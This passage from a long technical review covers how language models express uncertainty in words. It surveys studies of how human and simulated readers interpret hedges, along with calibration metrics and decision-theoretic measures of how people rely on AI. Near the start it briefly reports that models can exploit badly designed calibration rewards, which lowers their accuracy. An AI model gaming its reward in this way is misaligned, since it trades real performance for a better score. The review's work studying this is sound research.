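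Work in 2026 has refined this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from a reward for correctness, and uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) discusses the same reward as background for training models to reason about a distribution of answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit badly designed rewards in practice, which reduces accuracy, especially on harder questions.

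The choice between proper scoring rules can matter too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them, including the log and Brier scores, as rewards for training models to forecast news events, with the data and the amount of training held constant. All five favour honest reports in theory, but the trained models forecast differently. Band and colleagues, who used the log score in their objective, might therefore have got different results with another proper scoring rule.

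*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a sentence's confidence as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers would take from it. This addresses a problem with defining calibration relative to one reader. Suppose a model writes "probably" for claims that are true 70% of the time. If half its readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 80%, the average interpretation is right, but every reader is off by 10 points.

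Their method estimates how likely an answer is to be right, corrects the estimate using past results, and looks up hedging expressions that convey the corrected probability. Another model then rewrites the answer with those expressions. In the best version, which estimates confidence from the agreement among 20 sampled answers, the rewriting reduced ECE by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for how much the truth would surprise readers, which penalises errors more heavily when readers agree closely with one another. It is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true and readers agree almost perfectly about its probability. The paper's formula gives an expected penalty of about 0.5 if their estimates are near 80%, but about 0.4 if they are near 67%. A model trained on this score would learn to sound less sure than it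 should, a problem that does not affect the ECE results.

The readers in this study were three small language models. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' interpretations of hedges against a set of human annotations, which is useful. But the same three models supplied the probabilities for the list of hedging expressions and then judged the rewritten answers, so the test favours wording that these models interpret consistently. The reported reductions in ECE are for this simulated audience, not for people who read the rewritten answers and made their own forecasts.

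## The case for asking real readers what they believe

Band and colleagues told their human readers to take every phrase literally and to ignore what they already knew. People who ask a model about a rash or a parking fine get no such instructions. They may trust an answer because it is long, or doubt it because a chatbot misled them last week, and a researcher can't see either reaction in the text. On the second view of what to measure, a model communicates whatever people come to believe from reading its answer, so researchers have to ask them. On this view, a simulated reader's forecast only predicts what people would say, and it may be wrong.

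*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how people convey uncertainty, argues that most recent language-model research overlooks the nuances of human communication and the biases that affect it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured people's confidence in a model's answers directly and compared it with the model's internal confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between the two kinds of confidence, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

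### What people believed about the models' answers

In the study, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPT-4o-mini gave short answers to TriviaQA questions. For multiple choice, a model's internal confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose from the four options. For trivia, Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal confidence.

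They then asked each model to explain its answer. One physics question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, and its explanation of the collision contained no hedges.

In the first experiment, 122 native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, read explanations like this one. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's explanations, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they then picked an answer themselves. They received a fixed payment that did not reward accurate probabilities.

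Each entry in the table gives the ECE, then the AUROC. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
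| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini. The discrimination gaps were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. This is consistent with Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), whose paper *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* found that models are poor at conveying their internal confidence in their wording.

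The small calibration gap on trivia is misleading because it compares the sizes of two errors but not their directions. GPT-4o-mini was somewhat underconfident, but Steyvers and colleagues' separate measure of overconfidence implies that at least half of people's error on the same questions was overconfidence.

The choice of questions also affects these figures. Steyvers and colleagues selected 350 multiple-choice questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, spread as evenly as possible from low to high internal confidence, so people saw many more doubtful answers than usual. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those that people saw. Someone who correctly expected 85% accuracy on the larger sample would have been 22 points overconfident in the experiment, which is more than people's actual error. The trivia result is therefore weak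 evidence of how well people judge everyday trivia answers.

Selection matters much less for the multiple-choice results. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full set and 55% of the selected questions correctly, and PaLM 2 answered 51% and 50% correctly. These differences of 8 points and 1 point are too small to account for the calibration errors of 26 and 29 points.

Steyvers and colleagues pooled everyone's estimates to calculate people's ECE, because each person gave too few for a separate figure. Pooling can hide individual errors. Suppose one participant says 70% for answers that are right half the time, and another says 70% for equally many answers that are right nine times in ten. Together they look perfectly calibrated, but each is off by 20 points. The results therefore describe the group better than any one user. They still suggest that people who think they know a subject are no better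 at judging a model's answers about it. For GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.289 for people who rated their expertise in a subject above 50% and 0.292 for the others.

### Judging the model and forecasting the answer

These participants estimated the probability that the model was right, whereas Band and colleagues' readers gave a probability for their own top answer. Suppose a model answers A, and a reader gives A 20%, B 70% and the other two options 5% each. Steyvers and colleagues would compare the 20% with whether A is right, while calculating reader ECE would involve comparing the 70% with whether B is right. Someone who can spot a weak explanation but doesn't know the correct answer can be good at the first task and bad at the second.

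The two measures usually concern the same answer, because participants chose the model's answer in 82% of multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model (33% versus 39%), so their disagreement did not, on average, reflect better knowledge.

The estimates also imperfectly measure how sure the model sounded. Someone who knows that Lima is the capital of Peru can read "I'm not sure, but I think it's Lima" and say 100%, even though she noticed the doubt. Steyvers and colleagues interpret the estimates as perceptions of the model's confidence, noting that most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions. This assumption is reasonable for MMLU but weaker for trivia, where many people know some of the answers.

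### Length and wording

The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Each one began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or a single sentence with only the answer and the level of confidence.

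The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure" with all three models. Long explanations also produced more confidence than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Short explanations produced more confidence than the single sentences.

Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence for no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue to accuracy. A method that scores only a text's hedges would miss the effect of length.

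Steyvers and colleagues then asked whether people would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The experiment had assigned wordings regardless of confidence, so they simulated such a model from the data. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to answers with an internal confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" to the rest. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose original wording happened to match, about a third of the total, and recalculated ECE and AUROC.

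Matching narrowed the discrimination gap by one-third to two-thirds. The calibration gap shrank to 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for PaLM 2, and on trivia questions, people became better calibrated than the model's internal confidence.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same ratings. But the improvement does not depend entirely on this choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

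Another difficulty is that the explanations' length and content changed along with their wording. Many were shorter than the default ones, and brevity alone reduces readers' confidence, which helps people who are overconfident. Asking a model to sound unsure also changed what it said. One "not sure" explanation of the cart question began with the right answer, velocity, but ended by giving linear momentum as the correct answer. A third experiment, with 81 people, largely avoided both problems by asking the model to rewrite its default explanation at each level of confidence. People's ECE was 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for PaLM 2, and their AUROC was 0.678 and 0.689, so the improvement held up.

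The improvement in discrimination is partly a matter of arithmetic. If people are more confident in answers marked "sure", and the model is right more often when its internal confidence is high, then reserving "sure" for high-confidence answers will improve discrimination. The experiments establish that ordinary readers respond to these phrases strongly enough for this to work. They do not show how people would respond after weeks with a model whose "not sure" was reliable. Matching the phrases to the model's internal confidence also did not make participants' own multiple-choice answers more accurate, because they had little knowledge to fall back on when they doubted the model.

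### One phrase, many probabilities

Matching used only three widely spaced levels of confidence. Finer distinctions are harder to convey because people read the same phrase differently. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. The sentences contained 14 uncertainty phrases and described events that participants could not check, so their own knowledge had little influence on their answers.

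The most common readings followed the expected order, from "very unlikely" up to "almost certain". But on average, only 27.6% of responses to a phrase matched its most common value. The scale had steps of five points, so this measure counts even answers five points apart as disagreement. On a less strict measure, a typical person's average reading of a phrase was 8.9 points from the whole group's average.

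This variation limits how well a model can do with words. Suppose a model uses a phrase for claims that are true with probability $q$, and readers take it to mean probabilities with mean $m$ and variance $v$. If their readings don't depend on which claims are true, their average expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)+(m-q)^2+v$$

The model can eliminate the middle term by choosing a phrase whose average reading is right. It can reduce the last term only by finding wording whose meaning people agree on. In the earlier example, half the readers took "probably" to mean 60% and half 80%, and 70% of the claims were true. The variance of their readings is 0.01, which raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. The average deviation of 8.9 points in Belem and colleagues' study implies a variance of at least 0.008, so disagreement about meaning raises the score by a similar amount there. These increases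 are small compared with the 0.06 difference between forecasters A and B, but an individual reader's interpretation may be far from the average.

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent this variation by treating each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. They use Beta distributions, which are defined between 0 and 1 and have two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given mean, the distribution narrows as $\alpha+\beta$ increases. For "maybe" they suggest Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

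An ordinary ECE calculation would put every "maybe" in the bin that contains 50%. Wang and colleagues divide it among all the bins. With five equal bins, a single "maybe" counts as 0.10 of a case in the lowest bin, 0.25 in the next, 0.30 in the middle, and 0.25 and 0.10 in the upper two. If $w_{nm}$ is the share of case $n$ that falls in bin $m$, the proportion of true claims in that bin is

$$\bar y_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

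They weight the average probability in each bin in the same way and leave the rest of the ECE formula unchanged. The result depends much less on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries.

Treating a phrase as a distribution also changes what a calibration error means. Suppose a doctor writes "maybe" for every case and half the cases turn out to be positive. If "maybe" is given the single value 50%, her expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. With Beta(2, 2) and many narrow bins, it is about 0.19, the average distance of a reading from 50%. That describes her readers sensibly if the distribution represents different people's interpretations, but it is harsh on the doctor, who used the word for the right cases. Wang and colleagues intend the distribution to cover both disagreement between people and the range that one person has in mind, so the measure can't separate the two.

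The test used 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The X-ray report served as the forecast and the more detailed CT report as the truth. The language model Llama 3 8B extracted each condition and its certainty phrase, and a survey of radiologists supplied the distributions. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used low-certainty words such as "possibly" and overconfident with high-certainty words such as "likely". They were underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection, which is harder to identify on an X-ray.

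The method can also recommend different wording. It calculates how much the ECE would change if one phrase replaced another, then finds the set of replacements that reduces the error most without greatly changing how often each phrase occurs. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the recommendation was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may" in many reports. Such replacements reduced both ECE and the Brier score on reports set aside for testing. No radiologist tried to follow the recommendations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether radiologists could.

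The study also didn't ask the doctors who receive these reports what they believed after reading them. It surveyed radiologists on how they understand the phrases, and other doctors may understand "likely" differently. The study therefore measures writers against a typical interpretation, which is a weaker test than the second view requires.

### Scoring the audience's surprise

Yeh and colleagues' score for readers' surprise, which they call Faithfulness Divergence, also fits a Beta distribution to readers' interpretations:

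$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+y,\;\beta+1-y)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The formula treats the audience's readings as a prior belief and the truth as one new observation, which adds 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer is right and 1 to $\beta$ if it is wrong. When the readings are close together, the prior is firm and one observation barely changes it, so the factor $\alpha+\beta$ increases the penalty.

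Suppose an answer is wrong and readers gave it an average probability of 75%. The score is 0.74 if their probabilities have a standard deviation of 31 points, and 1.44 if the standard deviation is 9 points. Yeh and colleagues regard this as an advantage over the Brier score because they think a confident consensus should count as a worse failure than a vague impression.

The argument is sound for one person who is unsure what to think, but less convincing for a group. When readers disagree, some may be certain of a false answer and will be very surprised by the truth, even if the average reader is not. The average Brier score includes their full errors, so it rises with disagreement, while Faithfulness Divergence falls. A developer who wants to protect individual users has reason to prefer the Brier score.

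### Whether a simulated reader can replace people

The 301 participants in Steyvers and colleagues' first two experiments made about 12,000 judgements. These are enough to compare a few ways of writing but far too few for training, so in practice the first view of what to measure relies on simulated readers. Supporters of the second view can accept this only if simulated readers arrive at the same probabilities as people.

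The best evidence for simulated readers concerns the average meaning of common phrases. Belem and colleagues gave ten language models the same sentences as people, and seven of the models matched the typical human reading better than individual people did. GPT-4's average reading of a phrase was 4.6 points from the human average and Gemini's was 4.1, compared with 8.9 for a typical person.

However, the models' responses varied much less than people's. Sampling responses at random instead of taking the most likely one increased the variation for most models, but not for GPT-4. Such simulated readers can be used to estimate $m$ in the Brier formula, but they will underestimate $v$. This is a particular problem for Yeh and colleagues' surprise score, which depends on how closely their simulated readers agree.

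A model's own knowledge of whether a claim is true also biases its estimate of how strongly a speaker believes it. Belem and colleagues repeated their questions about the speaker's belief with statements of common knowledge, such as the name of a country's capital. The six best models rated the same phrases 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For the word "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a follow-up with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models again showed a difference of 6 to 17 points.

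This bias makes the text look better than it is. Suppose 70% of the claims that a model marks "probably" are true, and people who don't know the answers read the word as 70%. Their Brier score is 0.21. A simulated reader whose average reading is also 70%, but is 7 points higher for true claims than for false ones, would say about 72% for the true claims and 65% for the false ones, and would score 0.18. The improvement comes entirely from the simulated reader's knowledge of the answers. Band and colleagues told Claude to ignore what it knew, but Belem and colleagues had also asked their models only about the speaker's belief, and the models' knowledge still affected the result. Hiding the answer from the reader, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, is safer, but it works for judging tone and not for forecasting the answer.

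All ten of these models are old, and later ones may be better at setting their knowledge aside, but a more recent comparison still found sizeable errors. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate the confidence expressed in 10,000 hedged answers written by language models. GPT-5's ratings of the same kind of sentence had a mean squared error of 183 on a 100-point scale, or a typical error of about 13.5 points, compared with about 7 points for a much smaller model that Tao and colleagues had trained on human ratings.

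Real readers probably differ from these models by more than that. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings but kept only 12,762, discarding those more than one standard deviation from the average rating given by workers who had followed the instructions carefully. They then tested the models on 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, since a few workers gave 100 to outright refusals to answer. Others may have been honest but unusual readings. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and they treat averaging as a limitation of their data.

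The small model does show how useful a simulated reader can be when it has learned from people. It can rate the answers to a whole benchmark in about a second, and Tao and colleagues used it to compare many models' wording on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if it was uncertain, its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20, not counting questions it declined to answer. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's ECE, which stayed at 0.47. A typical error of 7 points is unlikely to reverse a contrast that large.

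Yeh and colleagues also used Tao and colleagues' human ratings to check their simulated readers, and found a correlation of about 0.85. The check is weaker than it looks, because Yeh and colleagues had already given the models human ratings of hedging phrases from the same study as a guide. Correlation also measures only whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it would be just as high if the models always answered 20 points above people.

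There is also evidence that language models interpret other models' wording too generously. Wang and colleagues found that models were better calibrated when they chose from phrases proposed and interpreted by GPT-4o than when they used phrases and interpretations from a survey of people. The phrases also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretation, but it is still a reason not to rely on models both to write hedges and to interpret them.

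Simulated readers also trust unhedged text more than people do. Band and colleagues' test counts an unhedged answer as a 100% forecast, and Yeh and colleagues instruct their models to give such answers a score close to 100. If the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment had put 100% confidence in every default explanation, their ECE would have equalled the models' error rates, which were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.37. Their actual ECEs were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.17, so they must have discounted much of what they read. A simulated reader that fully trusts unhedged answers therefore overstates how much those answers mislead people, and so exaggerates the benefit of adding hedges.

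How far a simulated reader can replace people depends on how the text states confidence. When the text gives confidence as a number, Band and colleagues' results support using a model to estimate average calibration error, but only for people who take the text literally. Neither Belem and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested numerical statements, so their results can't show whether someone who reads "75%" is then 75% sure.

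A simulated reader is a reasonable substitute for real ones when estimating the average meaning of a common English phrase for confidence, in a short sentence that the reader can't tell is true or false, but a poor one for predicting how one person will read the phrase or how much readers will disagree. The participants in Belem and colleagues' study were all in the United States and judged phrases in neutral contexts, whereas "unlikely" may mean something different to a patient reading about a fatal side effect.

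The case for replacing real readers with simulated ones is weakest for answers that mix numbers, hedges and plain assertions over several paragraphs, as most real answers do. Tao and colleagues' ratings cover single answers with a hedge, and Yeh and colleagues told their simulated readers to judge only tone and hedging. Steyvers and colleagues showed that people also respond to length. People also discount unhedged claims by an amount that no fixed rule captures. A developer who wants to use a simulated reader for these longer answers should first have people read and rate a sample without seeing the correct answers, and should keep the ratings of those who disagree with the majority.

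## The case for scoring decisions against a rational benchmark

An error in a person's forecast matters to her only if it changes what she does. Suppose she is deciding whether to appeal a parking fine. Being 20 points too sure that the fine is valid does her no harm if she would have paid it anyway, but an error of two points can lose her money if it leads her to file a hopeless appeal. Reader ECE and the calibration gap still count the first error as ten times as large as the second. The third view of what to measure is that researchers should score decisions, comparing people's payoffs with those of an ideal user who had the same information.

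Studies of AI advice have long looked at decisions, but mostly by counting how often people agree with the AI. They usually define appropriate reliance as accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this definition leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which on the usual definition means they followed it too often. The definition also relies on hindsight and counts all mistakes equally, whether the AI was slightly or much more likely to be right than the person.

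### The decision problem and its ideal user

A decision problem has four parts. The state is the fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested. The signal is everything she sees before choosing, and the action is what she chooses. The scoring rule assigns a payoff to each combination of action and state. A joint probability distribution links signals to states, and the ideal user knows this distribution.

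Guo and colleagues restrict the action to a choice between two answers. The person answers alone ($y^H$), sees the model's answer ($y^{AI}$), and then adopts one or the other. Let $y$ be the true answer and $S$ the scoring rule. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer and always taking the model's:

$$R_\varnothing=\max\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[S(y^{H},y)],\;\mathbb{E}[S(y^{AI},y)]\bigr\}$$

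The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of someone who perceives the signal $v$ perfectly, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the better answer case by case:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[S(y^{H},y)\mid v],\;\mathbb{E}[S(y^{AI},y)\mid v]\bigr\}\Bigr]$$

The difference, $\Delta=R-R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone can gain by judging when to trust the model. If it is close to zero, even someone who judges this perfectly will gain almost nothing.

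A person's reliance level $\gamma$ is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the model's answer. Cases of agreement don't count, because they can't show whom she followed. Let $B$ be the average payoff she actually earns, and let $R^m(\gamma)$ be the payoff of an ideal user who must follow the model exactly as often as she does but can choose the cases. Her shortfall then splits into two parts:

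$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m(\gamma)-B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, because the person fails to distinguish cases where the model's forecast is better from those where their own is.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a person and a model disagree on 100 yes/no questions, so exactly one of them is right on each. A correct final answer earns one point. The model is right on 60 questions. It gets 42 right out of the 50 where its stated confidence is high, and 18 right out of the other 50, where its stated confidence is low.

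Always following the model yields the baseline of 60 points. The ideal user follows the model when its confidence is high and keeps her own answer when its confidence is low, which yields 42 + 32 = 74 points. The available gain is therefore 14 points.

Suppose a participant follows the model in 40 high-confidence and 30 low-confidence cases, chosen at random within each group. She can expect 40 × 0.84 + 10 × 0.16 = 35.2 points from the high-confidence group and 30 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.64 = 23.6 from the low-confidence group. Her expected total is 58.8. An ideal user who also had to follow the model 70 times would follow it in all 50 high-confidence cases and 20 low-confidence ones, and would expect to score 42 + 7.2 + 19.2 = 68.4. The participant's reliance loss is (74 − 68.4)/14 = 0.40 and her discrimination loss is (68.4 − 58.8)/14 = 0.69. These add up to more than 1 because she scored below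 the baseline.

| User | Follows model (high / low confidence) | Points | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 50 / 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal user who must follow 70 times | 50 / 20 | 68.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Participant | 40 / 30 | 58.8 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Someone who always follows | 50 / 50 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Someone who follows half at random | 25 / 25 | 50 | 0 | 1.71 |

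The participant needs to pay more attention to the model's confidence. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, however, her main problem seems to be that she trusts the model too much, because on average she accepts 25.6 wrong answers and rejects 15.6 right ones. If she simply trusted it less, and cut her acceptances from 70 to the ideal 50 while keeping the same proportion of right answers, her expected score would fall to 53.4. The usual definition also counts the ideal user's 8 accepted wrong answers and 18 rejected right ones as errors, although nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

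Measuring calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. The 100 disagreements could come from 275 questions on which the model was perfectly calibrated, with a stated confidence of about 93% on 165 questions and 60% on the other 110. Suppose the person, answering alone, was right 73% of the time in both groups, and her errors were independent of the model's. The two would then disagree on 50 questions in each group, and the model would be right on 42 of them in the first group and 18 in the second. If she adopted the model's probabilities, her reader ECE would be zero. She would also follow the model in every disagreement, since both probabilities are above 50%, and would gain none of the 14 points because she ignored the evidence in her own first answer.

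### Three published experiments

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three earlier experiments. All three used conventional predictive models, not language models, so they test the method but provide little evidence about chatbots.

Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people performed better and trusted the AI more as it gave them more information. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis shows that people in almost every condition would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. The rational benchmark was only slightly above that baseline, because people's own judgements added little to the AI's. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and an AI do better together, since hardly any improvement over the AI alone was possible.

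They also found that people had less discrimination loss when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of the words behind its answer, while reliance loss was similar. This comparison is harder to interpret because both losses are fractions of $\Delta$, so a modest difference in payoff looks large when $\Delta$ is small. A single accuracy figure is also the same for every review, so people can't use it alone to identify which reviews the AI gets wrong.

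Gagan Bansal and colleagues had avoided the first problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. In the part that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. With the AI's help they did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of its answers didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this accounted for very little of the lost payoff. Most of it was discrimination loss, and people had captured only a small part of the possible gain. The practical advice therefore changes from reducing people's trust in general to helping them recognise which answers to trust.

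In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants assessed the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues report less reliance loss among those who answered first in their main analysis, but an improvement for the other group in an appendix that uses a more cautious estimate of the benchmark. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether answering first improves reliance. It is clearer that the AI's help improved people's probability estimates but not their yes/no predictions, so participants did not consistently turn better forecasts into better decisions.

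### What participants need to know

A participant can fall short of the benchmark through no fault of her own. If she knew only that the model was right in 60% of disagreements, and not how its confidence related to its accuracy, she could reasonably have followed it every time. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers may call a decision an error only if the participant had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. She needs to know the possible states and actions, how the researchers will score her, and enough about the link between signals and states to form the right probabilities. The researchers should also judge her by the rule that determines her pay, unless they elicited her beliefs with a proper scoring rule.

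Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. At least 25 judged participants by one rule but rewarded them by another.

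This can easily happen, as one of their invented examples shows. Participants decide whether to book flights after learning that an AI is 80% accurate at predicting delays. They also see its "confidence in its prediction" for each flight, but they don't learn how often flights are delayed or exactly which probability the confidence figure represents. A language model's statement that "I'm 80% sure" is no clearer, and Kumaran's experiments suggest it may partly reflect the model's tendency to keep the answer it has given.

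When participants have the information they need, the remaining loss can arise at four steps. They may start with a wrong idea of how common the event is (prior loss), misread the model's statement (receiver loss), weigh it wrongly against what they already believed (updating loss), or choose an action that doesn't suit their final forecast (optimisation loss). Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of these. Reliance and discrimination loss describe the resulting pattern of decisions but don't identify which step went wrong.

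By this standard, the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured on trivia questions doesn't prove that participants reasoned poorly. An ideal participant who didn't know how the researchers had selected the questions would have shown the same overconfidence.

In practice, nobody tells ordinary chatbot users how often a model's "probably" is right, or gives them a scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues reply to this objection that researchers can still study people who lack this information, but can conclude less from the results. A randomised experiment can show that people decide better with a model than without it, but it can't show that they used the model badly unless they had a chance to use it well. Hullman and colleagues also argue that withholding an experiment's rules doesn't make it more realistic, because people bring their own goals to real decisions, while participants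 who aren't told the rules guess at what the researchers want. For everyday users, the gap between their decisions and a fully informed benchmark is therefore best read as a missed opportunity. Developers might close part of it by publishing how often answers at each level of confidence are right.

### Calibration error measured in payoffs

Calibration error can also be defined in terms of payoffs rather than probabilities. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) starts with a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, when the actual frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this miscalibration, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change her decision on any day.

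For a given payoff function $U$, let $a^*(p)$ be the best action for someone who trusts the forecast $p$, and let $\sigma(p)$ be the frequency actually observed when the forecast is $p$. The loss from miscalibration is the average improvement from correcting the forecasts:

$$\mathrm{CFDL}_U=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[U\bigl(a^*(\sigma(p_i)),y_i\bigr)-U\bigl(a^*(p_i),y_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest value this loss takes for any decision task with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the umbrella example, the loss is zero for one task but not for all. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella is worth 1, getting wet is worth 0 and carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 in any weather. Carrying one is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. Someone who trusts a forecast of 40% carries an umbrella and gets 0.7, but would average 0.8 without it. The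 forecast is 40% on half of all days, so the loss averages 0.05 a day.

Hu and Wu prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

So an ECE of 0.2 can correspond to a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.04 to 0.4. A small ECE guarantees small losses for everyone who trusts the forecasts, but two forecasters with the same ECE can cause very different losses. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives a related guarantee for decision calibration, which limits how much users could gain by systematically swapping one action for another.

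CDL measures only what a person loses by trusting the forecast instead of making the best use of that forecast alone, so it can't replace the rational benchmark. The model with 275 questions is perfectly calibrated and has a CDL of zero, but someone who takes its confidence at face value still misses the 14 points she could gain by combining it with her own judgement.

### How much information the model adds

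Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, generalise the benchmark so that it can measure what any piece of information would add to decisions people have already made. Let $R(V)$ be the expected payoff of an ideal user who sees the signal $V$ and can choose any action, not just one of two recommended answers. If $D$ stands for someone's decisions, the complementary value of $V$ is

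$$R(D\cup V)-R(D)$$

If a person has used information $V$, her decisions must vary with it. If combining $V$ with her decisions would still give better results than the best use of her decisions alone, she has left some of its value unused.

In the worked example, a hypothetical analyst sees only whether the participant followed the model. The model was right 63% of the time when the participant followed it and 52% of the time when she didn't. Both rates are above half, so the analyst's best policy is to follow the model every time, which scores 60. If the analyst also sees the model's stated confidence, the best score rises to 74, so the confidence has a complementary value of the full 14 points. The participant's choices contained a little information about when the model was right, but not enough to improve the analyst's score under this payoff.

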